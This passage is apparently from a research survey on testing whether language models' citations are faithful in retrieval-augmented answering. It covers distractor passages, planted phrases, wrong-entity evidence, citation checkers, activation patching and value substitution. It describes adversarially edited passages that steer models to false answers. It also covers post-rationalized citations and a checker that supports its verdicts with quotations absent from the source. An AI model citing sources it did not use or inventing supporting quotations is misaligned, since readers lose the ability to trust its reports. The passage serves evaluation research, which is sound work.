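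Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Some of that drop comes from choosing the worst of up to five sentences, since the models averaged 46.6% with one approved sentence chosen at random. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random sentence, which suggests that it rarely made the right answer unclear. Testers who write their own distractors could check them on people in the same way.

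Four of the models also did badly with nonsensical text. When Jia and Liang searched for damaging ten-word strings without regard to grammar, average F1 fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. F1 still fell to 46.1% when the search used only common English words. An unnatural fragment can therefore disturb a model without matching anything in the question, which is another reason to use fluent distractors.

These results concern the models' answers and are not evidence about citation faithfulness, because the models cited nothing and a wrong answer can come with a faithful citation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide an example of such an answer in *RAG-Stress*. They edited one assertion in a passage so that it supported a specific false answer, and tested 15 systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without passages. In one case, the right answer was Tomb Raider and the edited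 passage supported Uncharted. The model answered Uncharted when the prompt told it to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken. If it had also cited the passage, the citation would have been faithful, since the passage supports that answer and evidently led to it.

The prompt strongly affected how often the systems adopted the false answer. On one of the three main datasets, GPT-5.6 adopted it for about 20% of questions under that instruction and 8% when the prompt let it rely on its own knowledge. For Search-R1, the rates were about 50% and 41%. On average, the systems adopted the false answer most often when it was near the end of the passage. Anyone using whole documents should therefore keep the prompt fixed and record where the misleading words appear.

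### Random passages and passages on the same topic

Models rarely cite random passages, so these are most useful as a control for more tempting passages on the same topic.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, built both kinds for 270 questions about 85 long documents. They searched for documents similar to each source, between 10 and 40 pages long, and then screened them:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, and the researchers removed the candidate if the answer was right.
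- A Claude model rated the rest on whether they shared the source's subject, gave away the answer and were a suitable type of document.
- A program rejected documents that contained the answer or had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 or more with the source.
- A person checked what was left.

The random condition reused the same-topic documents from other questions. This matches the two conditions well because both sets of documents have the same origin and similar lengths, and differ mainly in whether they fit the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

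| Model | Source alone | Two on topic | Two random | Four on topic | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

For GPT-5 mini, documents on the same topic lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random documents did, and the difference was significant when the researchers pooled the two context sizes (p = 0.016). Luo and colleagues call the effect "directionally consistent", but Gemini did better with four documents on the topic than with four random ones, and Grok did better with two on the topic than with two random ones. The researchers again measured the accuracy of the answers, so the result doesn't show which documents the models would have cited.

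A citation test should allow documents that contain the answer's words and reject only those that support the claim, as when screening a passage for a planted phrase. Luo and colleagues reject any document that contains the answer, which makes sense when testing whether a model can find it. In a citation test, though, their rule would admit a document about Germany's federal states that never mentions Berlin, which contains no part of the answer for a model to match. The screen also has to cover all 10 to 40 pages, since support could be anywhere in them.

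### The source's words without its meaning

Language models can write distractors that reuse a source's wording. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 mini a source document and asked for a text about a completely different subject. The text had to reuse the source's distinctive words, phrases and names, add no new terminology and come within 5% of a set length. They also told the model not to keep any of the source's relations, causes or order of events. The text failed if a reader could identify the source's subject from it.

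These requirements conflict because a text that contains "Carl Weathers", "Apollo Creed" and "Rocky" will remind most readers of the film, whatever else is in it. The researchers describe only one validity check, an instruction in the prompt, so the same model wrote and checked each text.

A citation test can be less strict, because it doesn't matter whether readers recognize the subject as long as the text doesn't support the claim. The tester could ask a model for a fluent paragraph that uses the claim's words but relates them differently, as in the sentence about Berlin banks. A different model and a person should then check that the paragraph doesn't support the claim.

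Rizwan and colleagues used 500 of these texts to test two automatic measures of summary quality. BERTScore, which compares a model's internal representations of words, scored the distractor at least as highly as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model would generate the text, did so in 20%. These results are a good reason not to screen distractors with BERTScore, but they are weak evidence of how a model would cite them, because a metric's score is closer to a checker's verdict than to a citation.

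A distractor made by rearranging a single sentence is easier to check. Rizwan and colleagues also used pairs of captions from an existing dataset, such as "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". Both captions use the same words, but a person can quickly see that one doesn't establish the other.

The researchers tested whether embedding models, which turn text into numbers to compare meanings, would place a caption closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor. The models nearly always did so when the distractor was a similar sentence about a different entity, but were less reliable when only an attribute or a relation had changed. Since many search systems use such models, a rearranged sentence is probably a realistic distractor.

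### The right kind of fact about the wrong entity

Suppose a doctor asks how well drug X prevents migraines, and the search returns a trial in which drug Y halved the number of attacks. The system replies that drug X halves the number of attacks, and cites the trial. The trial is real and the number is accurate, but it is about another drug. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, use the title phrase for this error in clinical question answering. (The migraine example is invented.)

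A controlled benchmark of 13 models varied several features of the test in combination. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models fine-tuned for medicine or biomedicine reached 86.7%, so specialist training did not protect against it.

The researchers then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but every remaining failure was a confabulation, where the model made something up. Counting only wrong-drug errors would have produced a perfect score, so a test of this kind should count both types of error.

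Caruzzo and colleagues separately tested a deployed system on 740 pairs of drugs and diseases and found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of cases overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs presumably have less published evidence, so a search returns more documents about other drugs. The 8% to 87% range comes from a different test, under conditions chosen to provoke the error, so the 7.8% and 13.6% rates are a better guide to how often the deployed system makes it in use. Both tests measured whether the answer attributed the evidence to the right drug.

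Caruzzo and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness and citation checks miss this failure because every claim comes from a real document. Their argument is convincing for checks that only look for the finding somewhere in the sources. But an accurate entailment model given the full claim, "Drug X halves the number of migraine attacks", should reject a trial of drug Y as evidence. The failure is more likely to go undetected when the sentence is "It halves the number of attacks" and "it" hasn't been replaced with the drug's name. Caruzzo and colleagues tested a remedy that checks whether the evidence applies to the drug in the question. It detected the error with 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall against human labels.

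### How this differs from planting a phrase

A citation of a wrong-entity document is incorrect whether or not the model used the document, because the document doesn't support the claim. In the migraine example, the model probably took its number from the trial. If so, the citation correctly shows where the number came from, and the error is that the model misread the trial. Like the earlier passage about Bonn, the trial influenced the answer without supporting it.

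A planted phrase makes that explanation less likely, because the model gave its answer before the phrase was added to the passage. A wrong-entity test mainly measures how often a system confuses similar evidence, so its rate should not be reported as a rate of post-rationalization or averaged with rates from planted phrases.

A tester can make the two kinds of test more alike by choosing a wrong-entity passage that contains the same answer. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" offers a different answer, so a confused model might reply "Vienna", leaving no original claim whose citation could move. With "Berlin was the capital of Prussia", the model can keep its answer and change only the citation. The steps would be:

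1. Ask for the capital of Germany with the original passages, and record the answer, "Berlin [1]".
2. Replace an uncited passage with the one about Prussia, and leave passage 1 unchanged.
3. Ask again, and use claim-aligned scoring to see whether the citation has moved.
4. As a control, replace the same passage with one about Berlin hosting the 1936 Olympic Games. This also contains the answer, but no fact about a capital.

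There appears to be no published test that does this with a wrong-entity document and records whether the citation moves.

Before running the test, the tester has to confirm that the two entities are different and that the fact doesn't apply to both. A brand name and a generic name can refer to the same drug, and a finding about a whole class of drugs may cover the one in question. Even the Prussia passage is no longer a distractor if it mentions that Berlin was also the capital of Germany from 1871.

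### Similar passages also mislead citation checkers

The models that check citations can confuse similar passages too. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Verma took citations assumed to be valid and replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or with another cited nearby, or changed only the page number. Changing the page number is an easy way to get a real, fluent distractor from the same source. The models then had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim.

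The table shows four of the configurations on court opinions. The middle three columns give the share of bad citations that each one caught.

| Checker | Unrelated case | Case cited nearby | Wrong page | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
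| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Across all 14, the checkers caught 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one case, the claim quoted a court as writing that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that was not on the page. It did this in about two-thirds of the wrong-page cases it missed.

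Some of the answers counted as misses may have been correct, because a different page of the same judgment can repeat the point. Verma had three legal analysts check only 23 citations from each dataset, and they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. But in 92% of GPT-5's misses that involved a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page, so a simple text search would have flagged them.

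Verma then told the models to check whether the specific page supported the claim. Every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations, and Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical but no better at telling wrong pages from valid ones. That seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages it caught rose from 36.5% to 51.5%, while the share of valid citations it rejected rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

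Smaller automatic scorers have similar trouble. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, took sentences from reference answers to ASQA questions. They mixed each sentence's own passages with the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with that sentence. A scorer that counted shared words ranked one of those five above all of the sentence's own passages for 22.5% of sentences, and one that compared embeddings did so for 6.6%.

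An entailment model did worst, at 41.5% on a smaller sample, partly because ASQA sentences often combine facts from several passages and no single passage entails them. The labels also record only which question a passage came from, so some of the "fooled" rankings may have been reasonable.

The same paper tested scorers against human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one entailment model scored 0.90 on short claims but only 0.53 on one set of long answers. MiniCheck, a model built for checking support, scored 0.88 on the short claims and 0.85 on the long answers. Because a scorer that works on one dataset can be barely better than chance on another, testers should check a scorer on labelled examples from their own data before relying on it.

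Those examples should include passages that are on topic but don't support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The citation passes on relevance because the textbook covers the subject, but it fails on factual support because the series is infinite. Six model judges disagreed on 263 decisions about relevance and 115 about factual support. They disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on topic but factually wrong. When screening distractors, the tester should therefore ask the checker only whether the passage supports the full claim, since a good distractor is meant to look relevant.

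## What a citation to a merely matching passage shows

When four planted words moved the Joker citation from the Heath Ledger article to a cartoon summary, Khan and Bhuyan counted the move as post-rationalization. They write that the model "knew the answer" and cited a source it had not used. To get from the moved citation to that conclusion, a tester has to accept five things:

1. The phrase moved the citation. The control run shows this, although without a placebo phrase the cause could be added text of any kind.
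2. The doctored passage does not support the claim, so the new citation is incorrect. This is clearly true of the cartoon summary, but Khan and Bhuyan did not check their other flagged cases.
3. The model picked the doctored passage for its words, and not because it took the answer from there. This is likely, though the added words might have influenced the answer too.
4. The model picked its original citation in the same way. The evidence for this is indirect, since the original context had no planted phrase to match.
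5. The model produced the answer from memory. Nothing in the test bears on this, because the Ledger article was in the context both times and the model could have read the answer there.

Wallat and colleagues' definition of post-rationalization covers two separate questions: where the answer came from and how the model chose the citation. Planting a phrase tests only the second.

### Two models with the same score

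In a hypothetical test, two models each answer 100 questions, and only passage 1 contains the answer to each question. The memory model answers every question from its training, without using the passages. The passage model learned none of these facts in training and takes every answer from passage 1. Both models then cite the passage that shares the most words with the finished sentence.

In the clean run, passage 1 shares the most words with every claim. When the tester plants a phrase in passage 4, the extra words give that passage the highest count for 14 of the 100 claims, so both models score 14%.

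None of the memory model's original citations is faithful, because passage 1 had no influence on its answers. All 100 of the passage model's original citations are faithful, because passage 1 supports each claim and supplied the answer. A 14% rate can therefore occur with any share of unfaithful citations, from none to all.

The 14% also doesn't measure how often a model matches words. Both of these models choose every citation that way, but for 86 claims they cite passage 1 because it shares more words with the sentence than the doctored passage does.

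The passage model's citations depend only on shared words, so they stop pointing to the true source when another passage contains enough of the same words. It is therefore fair to say that the model gets its citations right only by luck. Van Dort and Heuss would probably agree, since they expect a faithful citation to depend on the model having used the document to construct its answer.

Even so, the two models need different repairs. The passage model needs a better way of choosing citations, while the memory model needs to use the passages or leave out the citation when it hasn't used them. If a company replaces an outdated policy document, the passage model's answers will change with it, but the memory model may repeat the old policy and cite the new document.

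### Other explanations for a moved citation

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be obeying the prompt, which restricts answers to the numbered passages but doesn't explain what a citation means. After planting, the cartoon summary contains the exact words "Heath Ledger plays the", while the article has "Ledger played the Joker". A model that treats a citation as a pointer to matching words can therefore switch its citation to the summary without violating the prompt.

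Checking flagged cases by hand seems unlikely to settle how often this explanation applies, although they suggest it would. A person can see whether a passage supports the claim but not why the model cited it. Changing the prompt would be more informative. If the rate fell sharply once the prompt said that the cited passage must state the whole claim, the vague instruction would probably be the cause.

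There is some evidence that better instructions would not be enough. Van Dort and Heuss told their model never to cite a document for information it had not taken from that document, and it still cited irrelevant documents in at least 13 cases.

A model might cite a passage because it agrees with the answer, wherever the answer came from. Worledge and colleagues would call this corroborative attribution, and they warn that methods for finding corroborating sources "are not designed to explain model behavior". If the model is citing this way, it is a mistake to read its citations as reports of where its answers came from.

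The explanation fits the Joker case only if the standard of confirmation is very low. Worledge and colleagues describe several functions for scoring a source against a piece of the output. One returns 1 if the source contains the piece word for word, and another tests whether the source entails it. For "Heath Ledger", the doctored cartoon summary would pass the first test but fail the second. A model that checked whether a source supported the answer would have kept citing the article.

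A tester could separate confirmation from word matching by comparing the planted phrase with a sentence that supports the claim in entirely different words. If the model cites passages because they confirm the claim, it should cite the one with the paraphrase more often. If it is matching words, it should cite the one with the planted phrase more often.

A tester must control when the model sees each passage to tell whether a citation identifies the source of an answer or just a passage that supports it. The tester could have the model answer with only one passage in the context, then add a second passage that supports the answer equally well and ask for a citation. The second passage cannot have influenced the answer, so a model whose citations identify the sources of its answers should never cite it.

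The planted phrase might also change how the model produces the answer, as Wallat and colleagues suggested when they tested the altered passage on its own. If so, a moved citation would be little evidence about the original one, because the model would have produced the second answer differently.

Later work makes the idea more plausible. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the context, even a random one. For example, when they put the word "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes, the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100.

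Even a hundredfold increase in probability only takes a word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so a stray name will rarely become the answer unless it was already plausible. "Heath Ledger" is very plausible after a question about the Joker, but in the planted run the genuine source already contains his name, so a second mention may add little. The mention in the doctored passage probably matters more when that passage is alone in the context.

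Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models, and it was weaker in larger models. If hints explain the moved citations, larger models should move fewer of them. That result would not by itself show that hints are the cause, since larger models may also read passages more carefully.

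A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed. The tester takes the sentence the model wrote in the clean run, plants the phrase, and has the model fill in only the citation number. The phrase can't have shaped a sentence that already existed, so any citation that still changes must have another cause. If the rate fell from 14% to 5%, hints would probably explain much of the difference. Many hosted models don't let users supply the start of an answer, and asking them to add a citation to a finished text instead is a slightly different task.

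### Repeating the test on invented facts

If citations move because the model answered from memory, they should not move for facts the model cannot remember. There appears to be no published planting test on such facts, but it would be simple to run. Suppose passage 1 reports that Maren Solvik played the Lamplighter in a film called *The Salt Harbour*, and passage 4 summarizes a cartoon about another character called the Lamplighter. All of these are made up. The steps would be:

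1. Ask who played the Lamplighter without giving any passages. If the model names Solvik, discard the item.
2. Ask again with all five passages, and record the answer, "Maren Solvik [1]".
3. Plant "Maren Solvik" in passage 4, then do the planted and control runs as usual.
4. Run the same test on a matching set of real facts, and compare the attributable rates.

In the clean run, the model must have read Solvik's name in passage 1. If the citation then moves to passage 4, memory is not the reason. If citations moved about as often for invented facts as for real ones, that would suggest the planting test mostly measures how models choose citations. If they almost never moved for invented facts, memory would look much more important. A small difference would be hard to detect, since distinguishing 14% from 10% takes over 1,000 claims in each set.

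Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) produced the closest existing material in *MemoReason*. They turned 100 Wikipedia introductions into templates and filled each with fictitious people, places, dates and numbers. They searched the web and Wikipedia to check that the names did not exist. They also wrote rules to keep each text consistent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured must still add up to the stated total. Each introduction has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions.

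All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions when the facts were fictitious, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7%. Even on questions that only required finding a stated fact, GPT-OSS-20B scored 7 points lower. So replacing the facts changes more than whether the model can remember them. Unfamiliar names might also stand out more, which could make a planted phrase easier to match. Comparing only the questions that the model answers correctly in both versions would reduce the problem of lower accuracy, but not the problem of names that stand out.

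*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) is another source of material. It contains web-like documents about fictional events, with matching questions, and was built to study how models memorize their training data. Newer models may have trained on a public dataset like this, so it is essential to check whether they can answer the questions without the passages.

Tests with invented facts can show whether citations move when the model cannot draw on memory, but measuring how often a model relies on memory for real facts requires a different test.

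### Why a pass does not establish faithfulness

A model may also keep its original citation every time. The table adds two more invented models, which search for a passage that supports the whole claim rather than one with matching words. As before, only passage 1 contains the answer.

| Where the answers come from | How the model chooses a citation | Citations that move | Original citations that are faithful |
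|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Matches words | 14% | None |
| Passages | Matches words | 14% | All |
| Memory | Checks for support | 0% | None |
| Passages | Checks for support | 0% | All |

In these examples, the score depends only on how the model chooses its citation, and the share of faithful citations depends only on where the answers come from, so the score gives no information about faithfulness. Real models will not separate the two so cleanly. A model that reads its passages carefully to choose a citation may well read them carefully to answer too, but a tester would have to show that it does.

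Abbas and colleagues found that most of the models they tested attached citations to answers from memory about as readily as to answers from the passages, so a model that answers from memory could realistically pass the test.

The test's design also prevents it from catching one kind of unfaithful citation. Suppose passages 1 and 2 both say that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model takes the answer from passage 1 but cites passage 2 because it says the same thing. That citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if passage 2 had no influence on the answer. A distractor must not support the claim, so planting a phrase in one will not reveal this kind of citation.

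### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss used short questions from the PopQA dataset, each with a single fact as its answer, to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives a citation.

The model received each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a matched distractor, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" (an invented example). The prompt instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

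After giving the answer, the model can either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured citing by taking the difference between its scores for these two options.

They then used *activation patching* to find which parts of the model were responsible. As a model processes text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Patching copies some activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves an activation from the Louvre prompt and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries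 information about the landmark.

Patching can go in either direction. Copying from the relevant run into the distractor run shows whether an activation is enough to bring the citation back. Copying from the distractor run into the relevant run shows whether the citation depends on it. Van Dort and Heuss express the result as a fraction:

score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Each term measures how strongly the model leans towards a citation in that run. If the value is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after patching the distractor run, the score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6, so the patch restored half of the difference.

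Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation depends on several conditions holding together, not on any single part of the model. Disrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the leaning towards a citation, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This fits the pattern Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If a citation needs both A and B, breaking either one prevents it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

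One condition seems to be a shared name. The early layers process "Uganda" in the document and pass the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording is the same in both runs, so when patching the activation at the second "Uganda" restores or breaks the citation, the difference must come from the document. The researchers interpret this activation as a flag that the name occurs in both places.

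They had also expected the model's representation of its own answer, "Kampala", to be critical. If a model cites a document because it took the answer from there, the choice of citation should depend heavily on that representation. But the answer token was "not one of the most decisive drivers". They therefore argue that the model may choose the citation by a shallow rule, in a process separate from the one that produces the answer. They also describe a correct answer token as necessary for the citation, so the answer still matters somewhat.

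### Turning citations up and down

As a further check, van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of the parts they had identified by a fixed factor. Factors above 1 strengthen those parts, and factors below 1 weaken them. HotpotQA, in the table, is a set of questions that each require several documents to answer.

| Test | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA answers with a missing citation | 1.2 | Restored more than 90% of the citations |
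| PopQA answers with a spurious citation | 0.6 | Removed 9 of 13 citations |
| HotpotQA, citing exactly the required documents | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% of questions |
| HotpotQA, correct answer and exactly the required documents | 1.3 | Rose from 4 to 124 of 6,808 questions |

This is good evidence that these parts affect whether the model cites, but weaker evidence that changing them makes citations more accurate. Across the full PopQA set, strengthening them produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, so the factor partly controls how much the model cites overall. The 9 out of 13 result is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 87%. On HotpotQA, the improvement was more than twentyfold, but the model still failed the strict citation test on over 97% of questions.

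### How far this supports word matching

Van Dort and Heuss found a large effect from something as simple as a name that occurs twice, which makes shallow citation more believable. Their study doesn't show that planted phrases work the same way. In the Joker test, "Heath Ledger" matches the model's answer, whereas "Uganda" matches the question. Another difference is that they studied whether a model cites its only document, while a planting test examines which of several passages it cites.

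The two findings might still be compatible. The cartoon summary already shared "Batman" and "Joker" with the question, so it may have been a candidate for citation before anyone edited it, and the planted words may then have led the model to choose it. If so, invented facts should also move citations, since an invented name can match as well as a real one.

But the name match can be interpreted another way. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. The relevant document contained both "Uganda" and "Kampala", and a randomly chosen distractor would usually contain neither. The model's activation at "Uganda" in the question could therefore encode either the repetition of the name or what the document said about Uganda. The latter would suggest that the model was reading the document. A distractor such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would help distinguish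 the two, because it repeats the name without giving the capital.

A shared name can't explain every spurious citation either, because the 13 in the table were to distractors that probably didn't contain the name in the question.

The same limit affects the finding about the answer token. If the model wrote "Kampala" in both runs, once from the document and once from memory, the answer would look much the same. Patching it would have little effect, even if the decision to cite depended on it.

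Abbas and colleagues overstate van Dort and Heuss's study when they describe it as finding that citation runs in parallel to answering. Van Dort and Heuss did not map which parts of the model produce the answer, as they acknowledge, and they propose tracing both processes and comparing them. Some of their results suggest that the processes overlap. When they strengthened the parts of the model used for citation on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which should not have happened if the two processes were fully separate.

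Most of the patching also used one sentence template and only examples where the model clearly preferred to cite in one run but not the other. Other models may work differently, especially those trained to cite.

Signs of stored knowledge do not always indicate a bad citation. *FACTUM* (2026) reports that strong activity in a model's feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with memorized facts, helps the model cite correctly.

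Applying patching to a planting test would be the most direct way to connect the two lines of work. The tester would compare a run with "Heath Ledger" in the cartoon summary to one with a placebo name that has the same number of tokens. The genuine source and the question would be identical in both runs, so patching could show where the matching name takes effect and whether it changes the answer, the choice of citation or both.

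## Checking the result by changing the facts in the passages

A planted phrase tests how a model chooses its citation. A tester can change the fact itself to find out where the answer came from. If every passage says that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, a model that answers "1037" can't have read that date in the passages. Abbas and colleagues used this method, called value substitution, to measure how often claims come from parametric memory.

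This method was in use before it was applied to citations. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited a passage about the First World War to say that the United States had declared war on Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought.

### The procedure, with two real answers

Abbas and colleagues asked when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The steps were:

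1. Find a number that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, such as 1037. Skip the item if the number is also in the question, which the tester can't edit.
2. Replace the number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. Here 1037 became 1866.
3. Ask the same question again with the edited passages.
4. Label the new answer. If it gives 1866, the date came from the passages. If it gives 1037, the date came from memory. If it gives neither or both, discard the case.

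Qwen2.5-7B answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, so the label is "memory". In another item, the passages said that Apple made the first iPhone in 1967. The model answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited passages 2 and 4. These citations are faithful, even though the answer is absurd, because the model evidently took the date from the passages.

The label applies only to the number that changed. For the question of who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages dated the film to 1952. The model wrote that Jerry Reed played the character, gave the film's true year, 1977, and cited three passages. The label is again "memory", but the question was about the actor, whose name the model may well have read in the passages it cited.

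The label also describes only the answer given after the edit. With the original passages, the model's memory and its context agree, so the date could have come from either. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet for 191 of those it reported the false number after the edit. The passages clearly overrode memory in those cases, but it is harder to tell whether the model used the passages when they agreed with its memory.

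### How often the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues gave six models 800 questions from ASQA, each with five passages. The rate in the table is the share of labelled claims that came from memory. The last two columns show how many claims of each kind had a citation.

| Model | Rate (95% interval) | Memory claims cited | Passage claims cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (0.6 to 2.6) | 17% | 12% |
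| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (4.5 to 9.3) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (6.1 to 11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (6.0 to 11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (10.4 to 16.9) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (12.6 to 19.4) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

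Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rises with size. The intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap, so the evidence for this trend comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Model family also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

Longpre and colleagues had found a similar rise in T5, an older family of models. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the share of answers from memory grew from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion).

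This trend may not hold for the newest models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Both models are far more capable than those in the table, but they almost never fell back on memory. However, one false sentence is easier to accept than five altered passages, and the study didn't ask the models for citations.

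The prompt also has a large effect. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's memory rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That doesn't quite explain the result, because more claims would not by themselves raise the share that come from memory.

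The number of passages made little difference. The rate was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten, a gap that could easily be chance. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that an earlier question-answering model, FiD, relied less on memory as the number of passages grew, so the result may depend on the type of model.

### When rejecting the passages is good judgement

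A model may ignore an edited date because it never used the passages, or because the new date is implausible. Abbas and colleagues varied how far they moved each date to see how much the date's plausibility matters.

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

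The 7B model's rate more than triples between the top row and the bottom. The same model produced both rates, so much of the higher one must reflect how it responds to implausible dates. Abbas and colleagues accept this and call the rate "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the 2-to-5-year setting comes closest to measuring where answers come from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are the better figures to quote for these two models.

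Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, had seen the same pattern in six other models. One of their questions asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The source gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without it. When they changed the source to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20. A value-substitution test would count that last answer as a failure to use the passages, even though the model was right not to repeat a tenfold overdose.

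The Seljuk example has the same weakness. The false date is 829 years too late, far outside the widest setting in the table. This happened because the program treated a number as a year only if it fell between 1600 and 2029, and changed other numbers by multiplying them. Such cases are rare. Excluding them and the cases caused by two other faults in how the program handled numbers lowers the 7B model's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

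Even a small change can leave clues that a passage was edited. A passage that now dates the first iPhone to 2010 may still date the second one to 2008. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why earlier studies disagree. Models kept their original answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name inside an existing passage, but followed the passage about 96% of the time when it was fluent text written to support the false answer. Testers could have a language model rewrite each passage around the false value. They would then also need a rewrite that keeps the true value, to check that rewriting alone doesn't change the answer.

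### Answers that fit neither label

Between 19% and 24% of the answers in the ASQA experiment gave neither the true nor the false number. *ClashEval* contains an example of such an answer. Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1976. GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document and 1977 with a document that gave the year as 1987.

For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of 545 answers had no label. Its rate of answering from memory would be 10% if all of them came from the passages and 33% if all came from memory. The true rate is probably much closer to the reported 13.3% than to 33%, but papers should give the number of discarded cases so that readers can work out this range.

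Some discarded cases may have nothing to do with memory. Longpre and colleagues made a harmless edit by replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15% of the model's answers then matched neither name. This was partly because strict matching rejected correct answers with slightly different wording, but the result still suggests that some answers change after almost any edit. Running a harmless edit alongside the false one would show how many answers change this way.

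The 14B model often gave a different kind of mixed answer, in which it stated both values and objected to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, and added that the dates "seem unusually high". Abbas and colleagues found 140 such answers, about a quarter of the model's total, but only one from the 7B model.

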